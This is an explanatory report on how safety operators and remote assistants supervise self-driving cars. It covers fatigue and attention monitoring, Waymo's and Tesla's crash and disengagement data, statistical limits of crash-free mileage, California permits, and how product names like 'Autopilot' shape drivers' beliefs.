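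A camera also tracks the operator's eyes and head. If it detects drowsiness, it can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light, and it sends the video to several people who each rate it on a five-level scale. These raters also check on all operators periodically, and they cannot tell which videos the camera has flagged. This is a good design because it keeps the camera's judgement from influencing theirs. The scale has limits, though. One sign of its second-highest level is eyes that stay closed for two seconds or more, and a car at 40 miles per hour travels about 117 feet in two seconds.

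When an operator seems tired, a supervisor can call, suggest a break or send someone to collect the car. The researchers also propose giving operators small tasks during quiet stretches. For example, an operator might answer a prompt about driving conditions by pressing a particular button on the wheel. Missing one prompt can trigger another, and missing a second can alert support staff. Operators may ignore any prompt if they need to focus on the road.

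Whether these tasks help depends on why attention fails. Favaro and colleagues assume that people perform best with a moderate amount to do, so an idle operator needs more stimulation. Greenlee's group concluded that supervisors are overloaded, in which case another task could make things worse. Favaro's group acknowledges that any benefit is short-lived. It also suggests singing, different music or conversation for tired operators, though conversation is hard to reconcile with the consortium's ban on unrelated talk. No one seems to have tested which advice is better for safety operators.

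Little evidence supports the plan as a whole. Waymo cites research from aviation and other industries and ten years of its own experience, but reports no comparison of fatigue or missed hazards before and after it introduced the measures. The researchers say that several of the measures still need validation for this kind of work, and they recommend overlapping measures partly for that reason.

### What a camera can tell about attention

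An operator can be wide awake but not watching the right things. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) tried to detect this by comparing where an operator was facing with what was around the car.

An infrared camera, which works in poor light and through sunglasses, films the operator's face. Software finds the outer corners of the eyes and the angles of the jaw and uses them to calculate how far the head has turned left or right. The car's cameras and lidar locate vehicles and pedestrians up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side. If an object lies within a narrow band around the direction of the head, the system treats the operator as having looked at it. An object at the edge of the band counts half as much.

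The system then calculates the percentage of vehicles and pedestrians that the operator looked at. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases without using labeled examples, classifies each case as "regular" or "low" attention.

Seven people took turns as safety driver and completed a total of 25 laps of a route in Sydney. The analysis focused on a busy T-junction, and the system classified the driver's attention as regular on 15 laps and low on 10. All seven people had regular attention on their first lap, but only two kept it on every later lap. The researchers interpret this as growing complacency.

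The experiment cannot confirm this, though it may be right. The researchers had no independent measure of attention to compare with the labels, so they could not calculate the system's accuracy. The algorithm also had to divide the laps into two groups, so it would have labeled some "low" even if everyone had been reasonably attentive. A person who looks at fewer parked cars on the second lap may have learned that they are parked, and the system could not identify which objects mattered.

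It also tracks the head rather than the eyes and is not designed to detect fatigue. Fifteen metres is a short range, since a car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers it in about 1.3 seconds.

A more basic problem is that the system checks only whether the operator looked at objects the car had detected, and operators are there partly to notice what the car misses. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the system cannot check whether the operator saw her. It could still show that an operator rarely looks around, and it might have detected that Vasquez kept looking down if it had also measured the vertical angle of her head.

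Cameras can show that an operator is neglecting the job, but even better cameras could not show that an operator who looks attentive is ready to do it. Favaro and colleagues cite research in which drivers had their eyes on a threat and their hands on the wheel but still failed to understand that they needed to act.

### How often operators prevent a collision

Waymo has published unusually detailed data on its operators' performance in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). The paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with an operator behind the wheel, and 65,000 miles in 2019 and 2020 with nobody behind it.

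Once an operator takes over, nobody can observe what the car would have done by itself. Waymo estimated this by running the same version of the software on the recorded sensor data and simulating the next few seconds. If the simulated car crossed the recorded path of another road user, a model of human reactions predicted whether that person would have braked or swerved in time.

With operators aboard, the cars had 19 actual contacts, which Waymo defined broadly enough to include a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In 27 other cases, the operator took over and avoided a contact that occurred in the simulation. If the simulations are right, the operators prevented 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%. (Waymo's own totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated, because it includes one driverless collision and counts two actual contacts by their worse simulated outcomes.)

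The operators did not necessarily miss the other 41%. In most of the actual contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's car, which an operator can often do little to prevent. Depending on how many of the 19 were avoidable, the operators' miss rate could be from zero to 41%, which is far too wide a range for Templeton's calculation. The data also leave out occasions when an operator missed a mistake and luck prevented a collision.

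The simulations are also limited because Waymo's model is proprietary and gives each road user a single reaction, although people vary. The roads had speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour, and the cars did not drive themselves in heavy rain or dust storms. No developer seems to have published comparable figures since, so the best evidence on trained operators is now seven years old and comes from one company in one area.

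### Why disengagements do not measure safety

Schwall and colleagues found that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. If 29 did lead to simulated contact, there were at least 29,000 disengagements in total. Someone who knew only the total would learn almost nothing about the 29 important cases.

The number of disengagements also depends on the operator. Suppose two cars with identical software each make ten dangerous mistakes in a month. A careful operator takes over 40 times and catches all ten. A distracted one takes over five times and misses five of the mistakes, which happen not to cause a crash. The second car looks eight times better when the two are compared by disengagements.

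The place and stage of testing also matter. Insurance Journal's *It Turns Out That Humans Are Secret Weapon for Autonomous Vehicle Startups*, a Reuters report from August 2021, quotes a former Waymo operator who took over about 30 times a day in San Francisco. The car sometimes failed to stop fast enough for a red light or for a vehicle that slowed abruptly. Over an eight-hour shift, that would be one intervention every 16 minutes. Waymo was testing in a dense city specifically to find such problems, so the rate is less alarming than it sounds.

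Frequent interventions may even have made the operator better at the job. "You are on your toes," he said.

California's 2026 rules no longer require disengagement reports because, according to the state's DMV, they did not provide meaningful safety insights. Companies must now report takeovers made in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. The industry had asked for this measure, partly to avoid the work of reporting routine takeovers.

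The new reports should contain fewer irrelevant events, but they still include only the failures that operators respond to. Their contents also depend on what each company considers a malfunction. If every component works but the software misjudges a cyclist, it is unclear whether the takeover belongs in the report. The share of staged failures that operators miss on a test track would be more informative about supervision, but California's change does not address publishing it.

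### What operators say about the job

Waymo also held listening sessions with its operators, which revealed social pressures that a camera would not detect. Some operators took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague and were reluctant to report colleagues they felt close to. They tended to time extra breaks around their partner's needs instead of their own. Some assumed they were fine until their partner said otherwise.

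This resembles the loafing in Cymek's experiments, but among professionals doing their actual job. The partner is also badly placed to help, because someone facing forward in the passenger seat cannot see the driver's face clearly. Waymo therefore does not treat a second operator as sufficient protection against fatigue. It recommends that new operators start in pairs and work alone only after an assessment, and only with certain software releases. Waymo saves money when operators work alone, and it published no figures from the sessions, but its reasons are plausible and fit the experimental evidence.

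Mengdi Chu and colleagues studied the job more independently in *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), interviewing 26 safety drivers in China. The drivers described learning to cope with faulty software and adjusting their trust in it through experience. The researchers concluded that these workers bear risks passed down from the rest of the industry and have limited opportunities to develop their careers. Interviews with 26 people cannot establish how common these experiences are, but they suggest a problem for supervision. A company relies on its operators to admit when they are tired or have missed something, and those who expect to be blamed have good reason to keep quiet.

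## How operators are taken out of the car

Developers employ safety operators only until their cars can do without them. A robotaxi with an employee in the front seat saves no wages compared with a taxi, and the employee tends to watch less carefully as the car improves. Koopman and Osyk would let a company reduce supervision once the car alone is nearly as safe as an ordinary driver. Companies find it hard to know when a car has reached that point, because when an operator intervenes, they can't observe what the car would have done alone.

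### From two operators to none

Developers usually withdraw people in stages, although some skip a stage or return to an earlier one. The response times below are rough. They start when the person notices a problem, except in the last row, where they start when the car sends a request for help.

| Who supervises | What they can see | What they can do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators in the front seats | The road and the system's display | One steers and brakes, the other warns | About 1 second, or 2 after a warning |
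| One operator behind the wheel | The road, or the display by looking away from it | Steer and brake | About 1 second |
| An employee in the passenger seat | The road | Usually stop the car, but not steer it | About 1 second to press a button |
| An employee in a following car | The back of the car and some of the traffic around it | Recover a stranded car, and perhaps send a stop command | Seconds, if someone else has to act |
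| Remote staff watching live video | Whatever the cameras show | Stop the car or, in some systems, drive it slowly | Reaction time plus 0.2 to 0.5 seconds of signal delay |
| Remote staff who wait for the car to ask | The scene at the time of the request | Advise | Usually several seconds |

Going from two operators to one, as Uber did in 2017, removes an observer but leaves someone at the controls. Moving the remaining operator to the passenger seat is a bigger change. They still have the tedious job of watching a reliable machine, but they have fewer ways to correct it. A stop button can prevent a collision with a stopped truck, but it is little use if the car drifts towards oncoming traffic or halts on a railway crossing.

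A following car offers even less protection. At 40 miles per hour and a two-second gap, its driver is about 117 feet behind and probably cannot see a child step out in front of the test car. The following driver is more useful once the test car is stuck or needs shielding from traffic.

At the last stage nobody watches continuously, so nobody can catch a mistake the car does not detect. In the earlier example, the car gave a warning for 900 of its 1,000 failures, and the operator caught half of the other 100. With nobody watching, all 100 would go uncorrected.

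### What a supervised record can prove

A supervised fleet's crash record measures the car and the operator together. Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much a clean record proves. If crashes happen at random at a constant rate of *r* per mile, then

chance of no crashes in *n* miles = e^(−*rn*)

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a crash, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

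If a fleet with operators drives 10 million miles without a crash, the car and operator together probably crash less than once per 3.3 million miles. But if the operators miss only 1% of the car's dangerous failures, the car alone could still be failing dangerously as often as once every 33,000 miles. In general, the upper limit on the car's rate of dangerous failures is 3/(*n* × *m*), where *n* is the number of miles driven without a crash and *m* is the share of failures that operators miss. This limit rises as operators catch more failures, so a crash-free record is weaker evidence of the car's own safety when the operators are better.

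Developers therefore have to infer the car's failures from what happened when operators took over. Waymo did this in Phoenix by simulating what the car would have done without the takeover, but the data it published are not enough to determine *m* precisely.

Deaths are so rare that even an unsupervised fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that it is as safe as human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, contains the best-known calculation. Given an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

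Fleets have grown since then. Waymo added 50 million driverless miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). At that pace it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner. For every million miles, human drivers had 4.06 crashes of the kind people normally report to police, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). By the same formula, about 740,000 miles without such a crash would show that a car did better. But a car that rarely scrapes a bumper may still fail in an unusual situation at high speed, so a low rate of minor crashes does not guarantee a low rate of deaths.

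The formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues warn that a software update can make a car worse. Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count of miles. California's minimum of 50,000 miles per testing phase could at best show a failure rate below one per 17,000 miles.

Mileage alone therefore cannot justify removing the operator, and developers also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. ITS International reported that Nuro, which makes the automated driving system for Uber's planned robotaxis, set out to build one from simulation, closed-course tests and supervised driving. On a track in Las Vegas, its empty cars dealt with crossing pedestrians and vehicles that failed to give way, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante en la Bahía* (2026). Such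 tests show how a car handles dangers its engineers anticipated, but they are much weaker evidence of how it handles dangers nobody foresaw.

### Waymo

Waymo began running cars with an empty driver's seat in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2017, at first with an employee in the back. It opened the driverless service there to the general public in October 2020. By then it had published data on only 65,000 driverless miles. Even with no crashes over that distance, the data could only have shown a crash rate below one per 22,000 miles. Waymo therefore relied mainly on supervised driving and simulation when it first removed operators, and it limited the risk by starting in a small area.

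Waymo's driverless record is now large enough to be useful in itself, covering 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it claims a 95% reduction, which implies about three instead of 58.

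For this comparison, Waymo estimates the human figure from police reports in the same areas, then applies a 32% correction for injury crashes that drivers never report, Clubic explains. The correction makes the reduction larger, but it would still be roughly three-quarters without it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Their rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. A national average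 is therefore a poor guide to how the cars will do in a new city.

The institute's study used an independent method but relied on mileage data that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other companies do not have to publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for them.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car, but it matters less to whether Waymo's trips are safer than the average trips they replace.

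Koopman, in the same article, argues that dashboards of total figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. An average can fall while a particular fault persists. But raw crash counts overstate the danger. Waymo reported 797 crashes to the federal government in six months, under rules that count any physical contact. When the IIHS reviewed 736 reports from automated vehicles, it judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the incidents to police.

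Waymo still cannot show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. Waymo's car did not contribute to the crash, but a fair comparison has to count the death because the human rate also includes deaths in crashes that another driver caused. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the final American figure of 1.33 for 2022. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

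### Tesla in Austin

When Tesla's Austin service opened in June 2025, riders filmed the safety monitors in the passenger seat with a thumb on the door-release button, apparently ready to use it to stop the car.

An incident the next month shows the limits of this arrangement, because the monitor had the best view of the obstacle but a remote operator was steering. The car had stopped and the monitor could not get it moving again, so the remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (2026), which relays the news site Electrek's analysis of federal filings.

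Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised that the whole fleet would operate without monitors by the end of 2025, but he did not announce the first rides without them until January 2026. Observers reported that other Tesla cars were following the cars on those rides. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reports that the whole fleet began operating without monitors around August 2026, if at all. Robotaxi Tracker, a website that collects riders' observations, had logged 170 rides in 54 cars in Austin over two weeks, all without a monitor.

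The tracker's evidence is useful because it does not come from Tesla, but its contributors record the rides they happen to notice, which may not be typical. Even if the 170 rides were a random sample, by the same formula up to about 1.8% of rides could still have a monitor. Passengers also cannot tell whether someone is watching remotely. Engadget notes that some earlier rides that seemed unsupervised turned out to be connected to remote human drivers.

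The federal filings also suggest that some cars still had monitors. In August, a Cybercab with a monitor aboard drove into a flooded pothole in Austin at 5 miles per hour, according to a filing described in AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). The Cybercab is Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, and its production version has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had not yet opened it to the public, so the tracker may still have been right about the ordinary service.

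By autumn 2026, Tesla had filed 43 robotaxi crash reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), up from 22 in July. The median speed before the crash was 1 mile per hour, and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026). Tesla said its cars drove 3.11 million driverless miles from January to mid-October without an injury. These figures can't be used to calculate a valid crash rate, because some of the 43 reports involve cars with safety monitors, whose miles Tesla leaves out.

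Taken at face value, no injuries in 3.11 million miles is a good result. It puts the rate of injury crashes below about one per million miles, compared with Waymo's estimate of 3.8 for human drivers. But Tesla's cars drive mostly at low speeds in restricted areas, where injuries should be rarer, and Waymo's estimate comes partly from other cities. A fair comparison would require data on human drivers on the same streets and a way for outsiders to check Tesla's mileage.

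Tesla also tests Cybercabs with steering wheels and drivers in places where it has no driverless permit. It reports their crashes separately, under Level 2 driver assistance, so its driverless record comes from its easiest roads. One of these cars hit another at 53 miles per hour on a highway near Philadelphia in September 2026.

### Nuro, Lucid and Uber

Nuro's cars went through the stages in a more orderly way. In October 2025, people were still driving its Lucid Gravity test cars by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). The cars began driving themselves that December with an operator behind the wheel. In April 2026, Uber employees started riding as passengers with the operator still in the car, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*.

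On 24 November 2026, after almost a year of supervised driving, the companies announced tests with nobody aboard in four cities south of San Francisco. Uber employees will ride in the driverless cars before the public does. The companies have postponed the public launch from late 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. Nuro's chief operating officer said they needed time to refine the product and get the remaining permits.

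Adding passengers and removing the operator at different times is sensible, because each change brings its own problems. Passengers leave doors open or ask to stop in awkward places, and it is better to discover these problems while someone is still at the wheel.

But the public cannot check the decision. Nuro told the US Senate in March 2026 that it had driven more than 1.7 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. That total includes miles driven since 2018 and in other vehicles, and it does not separate supervised from driverless miles. The claim also covers only incidents that were Nuro's fault, while Waymo and the IIHS count every crash regardless of who caused it.

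### Aurora

In 2025, the truck developer Aurora put an observer back in its driverless trucks at the request of their manufacturer. Later that year, it told investors that it planned to run trucks from another manufacturer, International, without an observer in 2026.

In February 2026, Gerardo Interiano answered a senator's questions on Aurora's behalf in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. He described a fleet of driverless trucks and did not mention the observer.

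Whether a truck with an observer counts as driverless depends on what the observer may do. The miles are fair evidence of how the truck drives alone if the observer never intervenes, but if the observer can stop the truck, they have the same weakness as any other supervised miles. A company that publishes driverless mileage should therefore state who was aboard and what controls they had. The manufacturer's request also shows that a developer does not always decide alone when to remove people, since its suppliers have reputations to protect too.

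### Advice and remote driving

When the last employee leaves the car, staff in an office take over some of the work. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies what their remote staff do. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) summarises their answers, including the signal delay in each direction in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | Can remote staff drive the car? | One-way delay |
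|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, though it has a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 ms |

Delay matters much more in remote driving, where a person at a distance steers and brakes, than in remote assistance, where the person gives advice and the car decides whether and how to follow it. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels almost 18 feet in that time.

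Tesla limits the danger by requiring the car to be almost stationary before remote staff take over, but minor crashes have still happened. In five of the crashes it had reported by September 2026, a remote operator was in control. One operator hit a parked SUV at 0.4 miles per hour, and another hit a dumpster at about 1 mile per hour. At that speed, a car moves about five inches during a 300 ms delay, so a poor view of the gap seems a more likely cause than the delay.

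In remote assistance, the human takes much longer to think than the signal takes to travel. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". A car at 40 miles per hour would travel nearly 600 feet in ten seconds. Waymo accepts that its staff cannot help avoid a collision and says the car must do so itself. If the connection fails, its cars are supposed to find a safe place to stop. Aurora, Motional, Nuro and Zoox described similar arrangements.

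Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Chinese regulators long required about one for every three, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), which presents Waymo's ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio does prove that nobody is secretly driving all the cars, but it is consistent both with cars that rarely need help and with cars that often need a little. If every assistant were always busy, each car could receive 84 seconds of help an hour. Assuming ten seconds per request for illustration, that is one request every seven minutes.

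Asking how often the cars request help is the obvious way to find out, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it would be uninformative because its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. Motional disclosed only what its requests were about. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests progress on that problem but doesn't show how many requests remain.

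Waymo has a point, because a count of requests has the same flaw as a count of disengagements. A cautious car sends more requests than a reckless one. A count of how often staff gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it would be more informative.

### Do remote assistants have a safety role?

Koopman has argued that companies use the word "assistance" to obscure a safety role. If a remote worker's wrong answer can lead to a crash, that worker helps keep the car safe, even without steering it. The company should select, train and supervise the worker accordingly.

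Waymo responds to such criticism by saying that its system always does the driving and can reject any suggestion it assesses as unsafe. In one example from its letter, a car waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. In 2025 an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, also confirmed that the programme met the industry's definition of remote assistance. The audit establishes that the staff do not drive, which Koopman does not dispute.

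A case investigated by the NTSB supports Koopman. After a remote assistant gave it incorrect information, a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Markey's office suggests that a slow connection or an assistant without an American driving licence might have been responsible, but it offers no evidence for either.

A car can reject advice that conflicts with something it has detected, such as a cyclist in its path, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer about something it could not identify. In SAE International's example of the empty bag, the car would be just as likely to proceed if the assistant had mistaken a solid object for a bag. Remote assistants therefore have a safety role, but a much smaller one than safety operators, because they deal only with the situations that the car flags as difficult.

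The companies already treat the work as tiring and consequential. They test staff for drugs, check their driving records and restrict personal phones, but work schedules vary widely. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo trains them in local road rules but reserves the most complex cases for staff in the United States.

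No federal standard covers any of this. Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was preparing a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, signal delay and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### What a permit allows

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with an operator, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. To run a robotaxi service, a company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers.

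Nuro had to satisfy both agencies. The DMV approved driverless tests of its Lucid cars in May 2026, six months before the tests began. The permit allows testing in two counties, day and night, at up to 45 miles per hour, according to Electrek. Nuro had already held a driverless permit for six years, but only for a low-speed delivery vehicle, according to TechCrunch's *Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch*. Nuro may also carry passengers with an operator aboard, but needs a further permit from the Commission to carry them without one. Six companies were allowed to test driverless cars in the state by November 2026, Infobae reports.

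An advantage of this system is that regulators can reverse one stage without ending the whole programme. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Cruise could still test with operators. The state imposed a still narrower restriction in November 2026, when it banned Waymo only from freeways.

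California also regulates some of the people who replace the operator. Nuro told Markey that the DMV reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to Nuro's permits, and Zoox cited state requirements for training its remote assistants. But the regulator is as short of evidence as the developer, so approval depends heavily on the company's safety case.

Which permit a company needs can depend on where its employee sits in the car. In California, the operator in a supervised test must sit behind the wheel, so a car with a monitor only in the passenger seat, like Tesla's in Austin, would need a driverless permit. Texas required no state permit for either arrangement when Tesla's service opened in June 2025.

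## How the public forms its idea of what the cars can do

A pedestrian who sees an employee in the front seat of a robotaxi cannot tell which permit the company holds, or whether the employee can steer the car or only stop it. Few people read crash statistics. Most judge the cars by what they see in traffic, product names, and company promises, all of which can mislead people into overestimating or underestimating what the cars can do.

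### What an operator in the car seems to prove

People who see an employee behind the wheel of a test car can draw opposite conclusions about what the car can do. Some reason that no company would pay someone to sit there unless the car needed help. Others see the wheel turn by itself and assume the operator is there only to satisfy a regulator. Onlookers can't tell which view is closer to the truth because they can't see how often the operator has to step in. A smooth intervention looks like ordinary driving, so they credit the car with something the operator did.

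Passengers see more, but still too little to judge how much a car relies on its operator. If a car needs help once every 1,000 miles, a passenger on a five-mile ride has a 1 in 200 chance of seeing the operator step in, and someone who took 100 such rides would have about a 60% chance of never seeing it. Yet in the earlier hypothetical example, a car at that stage depended almost entirely on its operator.

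When nobody is in the driver's seat, passengers cannot see the remote assistants who help the car, so they may credit the car with a decision that a person made. Other people have heard about the remote staff and suspect that someone is secretly driving every car, although Waymo has far too few assistants for that.

Researchers have done little to measure how a visible operator changes what people believe, but there is better evidence that people like having one. In AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020), a survey by the American motoring organisation, 69% of respondents said they would feel safer in a self-driving car with a human backup driver, compared with 47% who said the same about knowing that the car had passed rigorous tests. On an automated minibus in southern England, 88% of 115 riders agreed that they felt safe because a human operator was aboard. That question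 asked about both whether riders felt safe and why, so a rider who felt safe for some other reason had no good way to answer it.

Riders may also want an employee aboard for reasons other than the driving. *Factors Influencing and Contributing to Perceived Safety of Passengers during Driverless Shuttle* notes that being alone with strangers is one of the greatest sources of anxiety on public transport, and that people worry about harassment in a shuttle without staff. Wanting an attendant is therefore weak evidence that a rider doubts the technology.

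*Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* describes 119 people who rode through mixed traffic in Berlin in a shuttle with an employee aboard as a "hidden steward". The factors they linked to their sense of safety included the shuttle's low speed, its handling of objects in its path and the emergency button. Every passenger rode with the hidden steward, so the results cannot show what difference a visible one would have made.

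Seeing the vehicle fail may matter more than seeing the operator. *Rider trust and the role of the operator in automated shuttles* draws on 70 surveys before rides and 236 afterwards. Riders who went through an emergency stop had a worse experience and tended to think the operator needed to intervene. People who rode repeatedly were more positive, but the correlations were weak. Also, people who disliked their first ride probably didn't come back.

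There is even less evidence about pedestrians. In 2016, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford disguised a driver as a car seat, so the car looked empty, and watched how 67 people dealt with it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. People mostly managed smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. The study was a trial of the method and did not measure how much the missing driver changed anyone's sense of risk.

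A better experiment, which no one seems to have published, would randomly assign people to otherwise identical rides with or without a visible operator, then ask them how often they think the car needs help.

### What a name adds

The evidence on names is better. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Each driver heard two names, chosen at random from five names for Level 2 systems, and said which activities would be safe while the system was on. The interviewers did not say who made the systems or what the systems could do.

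In a survey reported in IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its driver-assistance system. For each of the other names in the survey, 33% or fewer thought so. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names. About 800 people answered for each name, so a gap of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

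The word may be only part of the explanation. Autopilot was by far the best known of the five by 2018, so some respondents must have been thinking of Tesla's reputation. The other names may also have led people to expect too little. Cadillac's Super Cruise, for example, does let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped freeways.

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, invented two names for one system so that its reputation would not influence participants. They recruited 90 people who had never driven a Level 2 car and covered the badges on a Cadillac with Super Cruise. Half the participants learned to use "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility, while the other half learned to use "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what it could do. Within each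 half, some people read a booklet, some watched a video and some had a demonstration on the road.

Both versions contained the same essential safety information, and neither contained anything false, but they presented the information differently. The AutonoDrive video showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and its narrator hurried through the limitations in a flat voice. In the DriveAssist video, she kept her hands in her lap near the wheel.

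After the training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road at all times. But the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident than the others that the car would avoid each of eight possible collisions without help. Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a quiet freeway.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system could not respond to vehicles beside it | 84% | 44% |
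| Knew after the drive that it could not respond to vehicles behind it | 89% | 69% |
| Share of observed time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Share of observed time with both feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than 5 seconds to retake the wheel after an unexpected alert | 6% | 23% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

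The difference in slow takeovers may be due to chance, since Singer and Jenness found no significant effect of the branding with a four-second cutoff. Drivers were allowed to take both hands off the wheel in this car, so doing so indicates confidence rather than misuse. Because the name, the pictures and the tone all changed together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name.

The drive narrowed the gap between the groups, mainly because the DriveAssist group became more confident. Afterwards, the groups differed significantly on only three of the eight collisions. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. Their drive had been uneventful and on a good road, so they had seen what the system did well but very little of what it couldn't do.

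Experience can correct a false belief if it exposes the error. Singer and Jenness describe an earlier simulator experiment in which 51 people read an accurate, an incomplete or an unduly negative account of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Their beliefs became more accurate over three drives. The group whose account left out potential problems lost trust and ended up trusting the system least. In a later road study of 15 drivers, those who never encountered a limitation tended to forget that it existed.

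Drivers can also misunderstand technical terms. In *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated 13 terms on a scale from "human driver is entirely responsible" to "vehicle is entirely responsible". Their ratings of several terms did not match the technical definitions, so replacing a brand name with an engineer's term doesn't guarantee that buyers will understand it.

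In 2020 Liza Dixon, who researches how people interact with automated vehicles, coined the term *autonowashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, for making unverified or misleading claims about how much human supervision a partly automated product needs. The definition is useful because it concerns supervision rather than performance. A maker can accurately describe how well a car steers and still be autonowashing if it implies that nobody has to supervise it.

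The AutonoDrive video shows how hard it would be to turn the idea into law. Every statement in it was true, but it was part of a campaign that left people with false beliefs. It is much easier for a regulator to prove that a sentence is false than to prove that a smile or a tone of voice is misleading.

### What California and China now forbid

In November 2023, California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with these features could not drive themselves when Tesla made the claim, and they still couldn't at the time of the ruling, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

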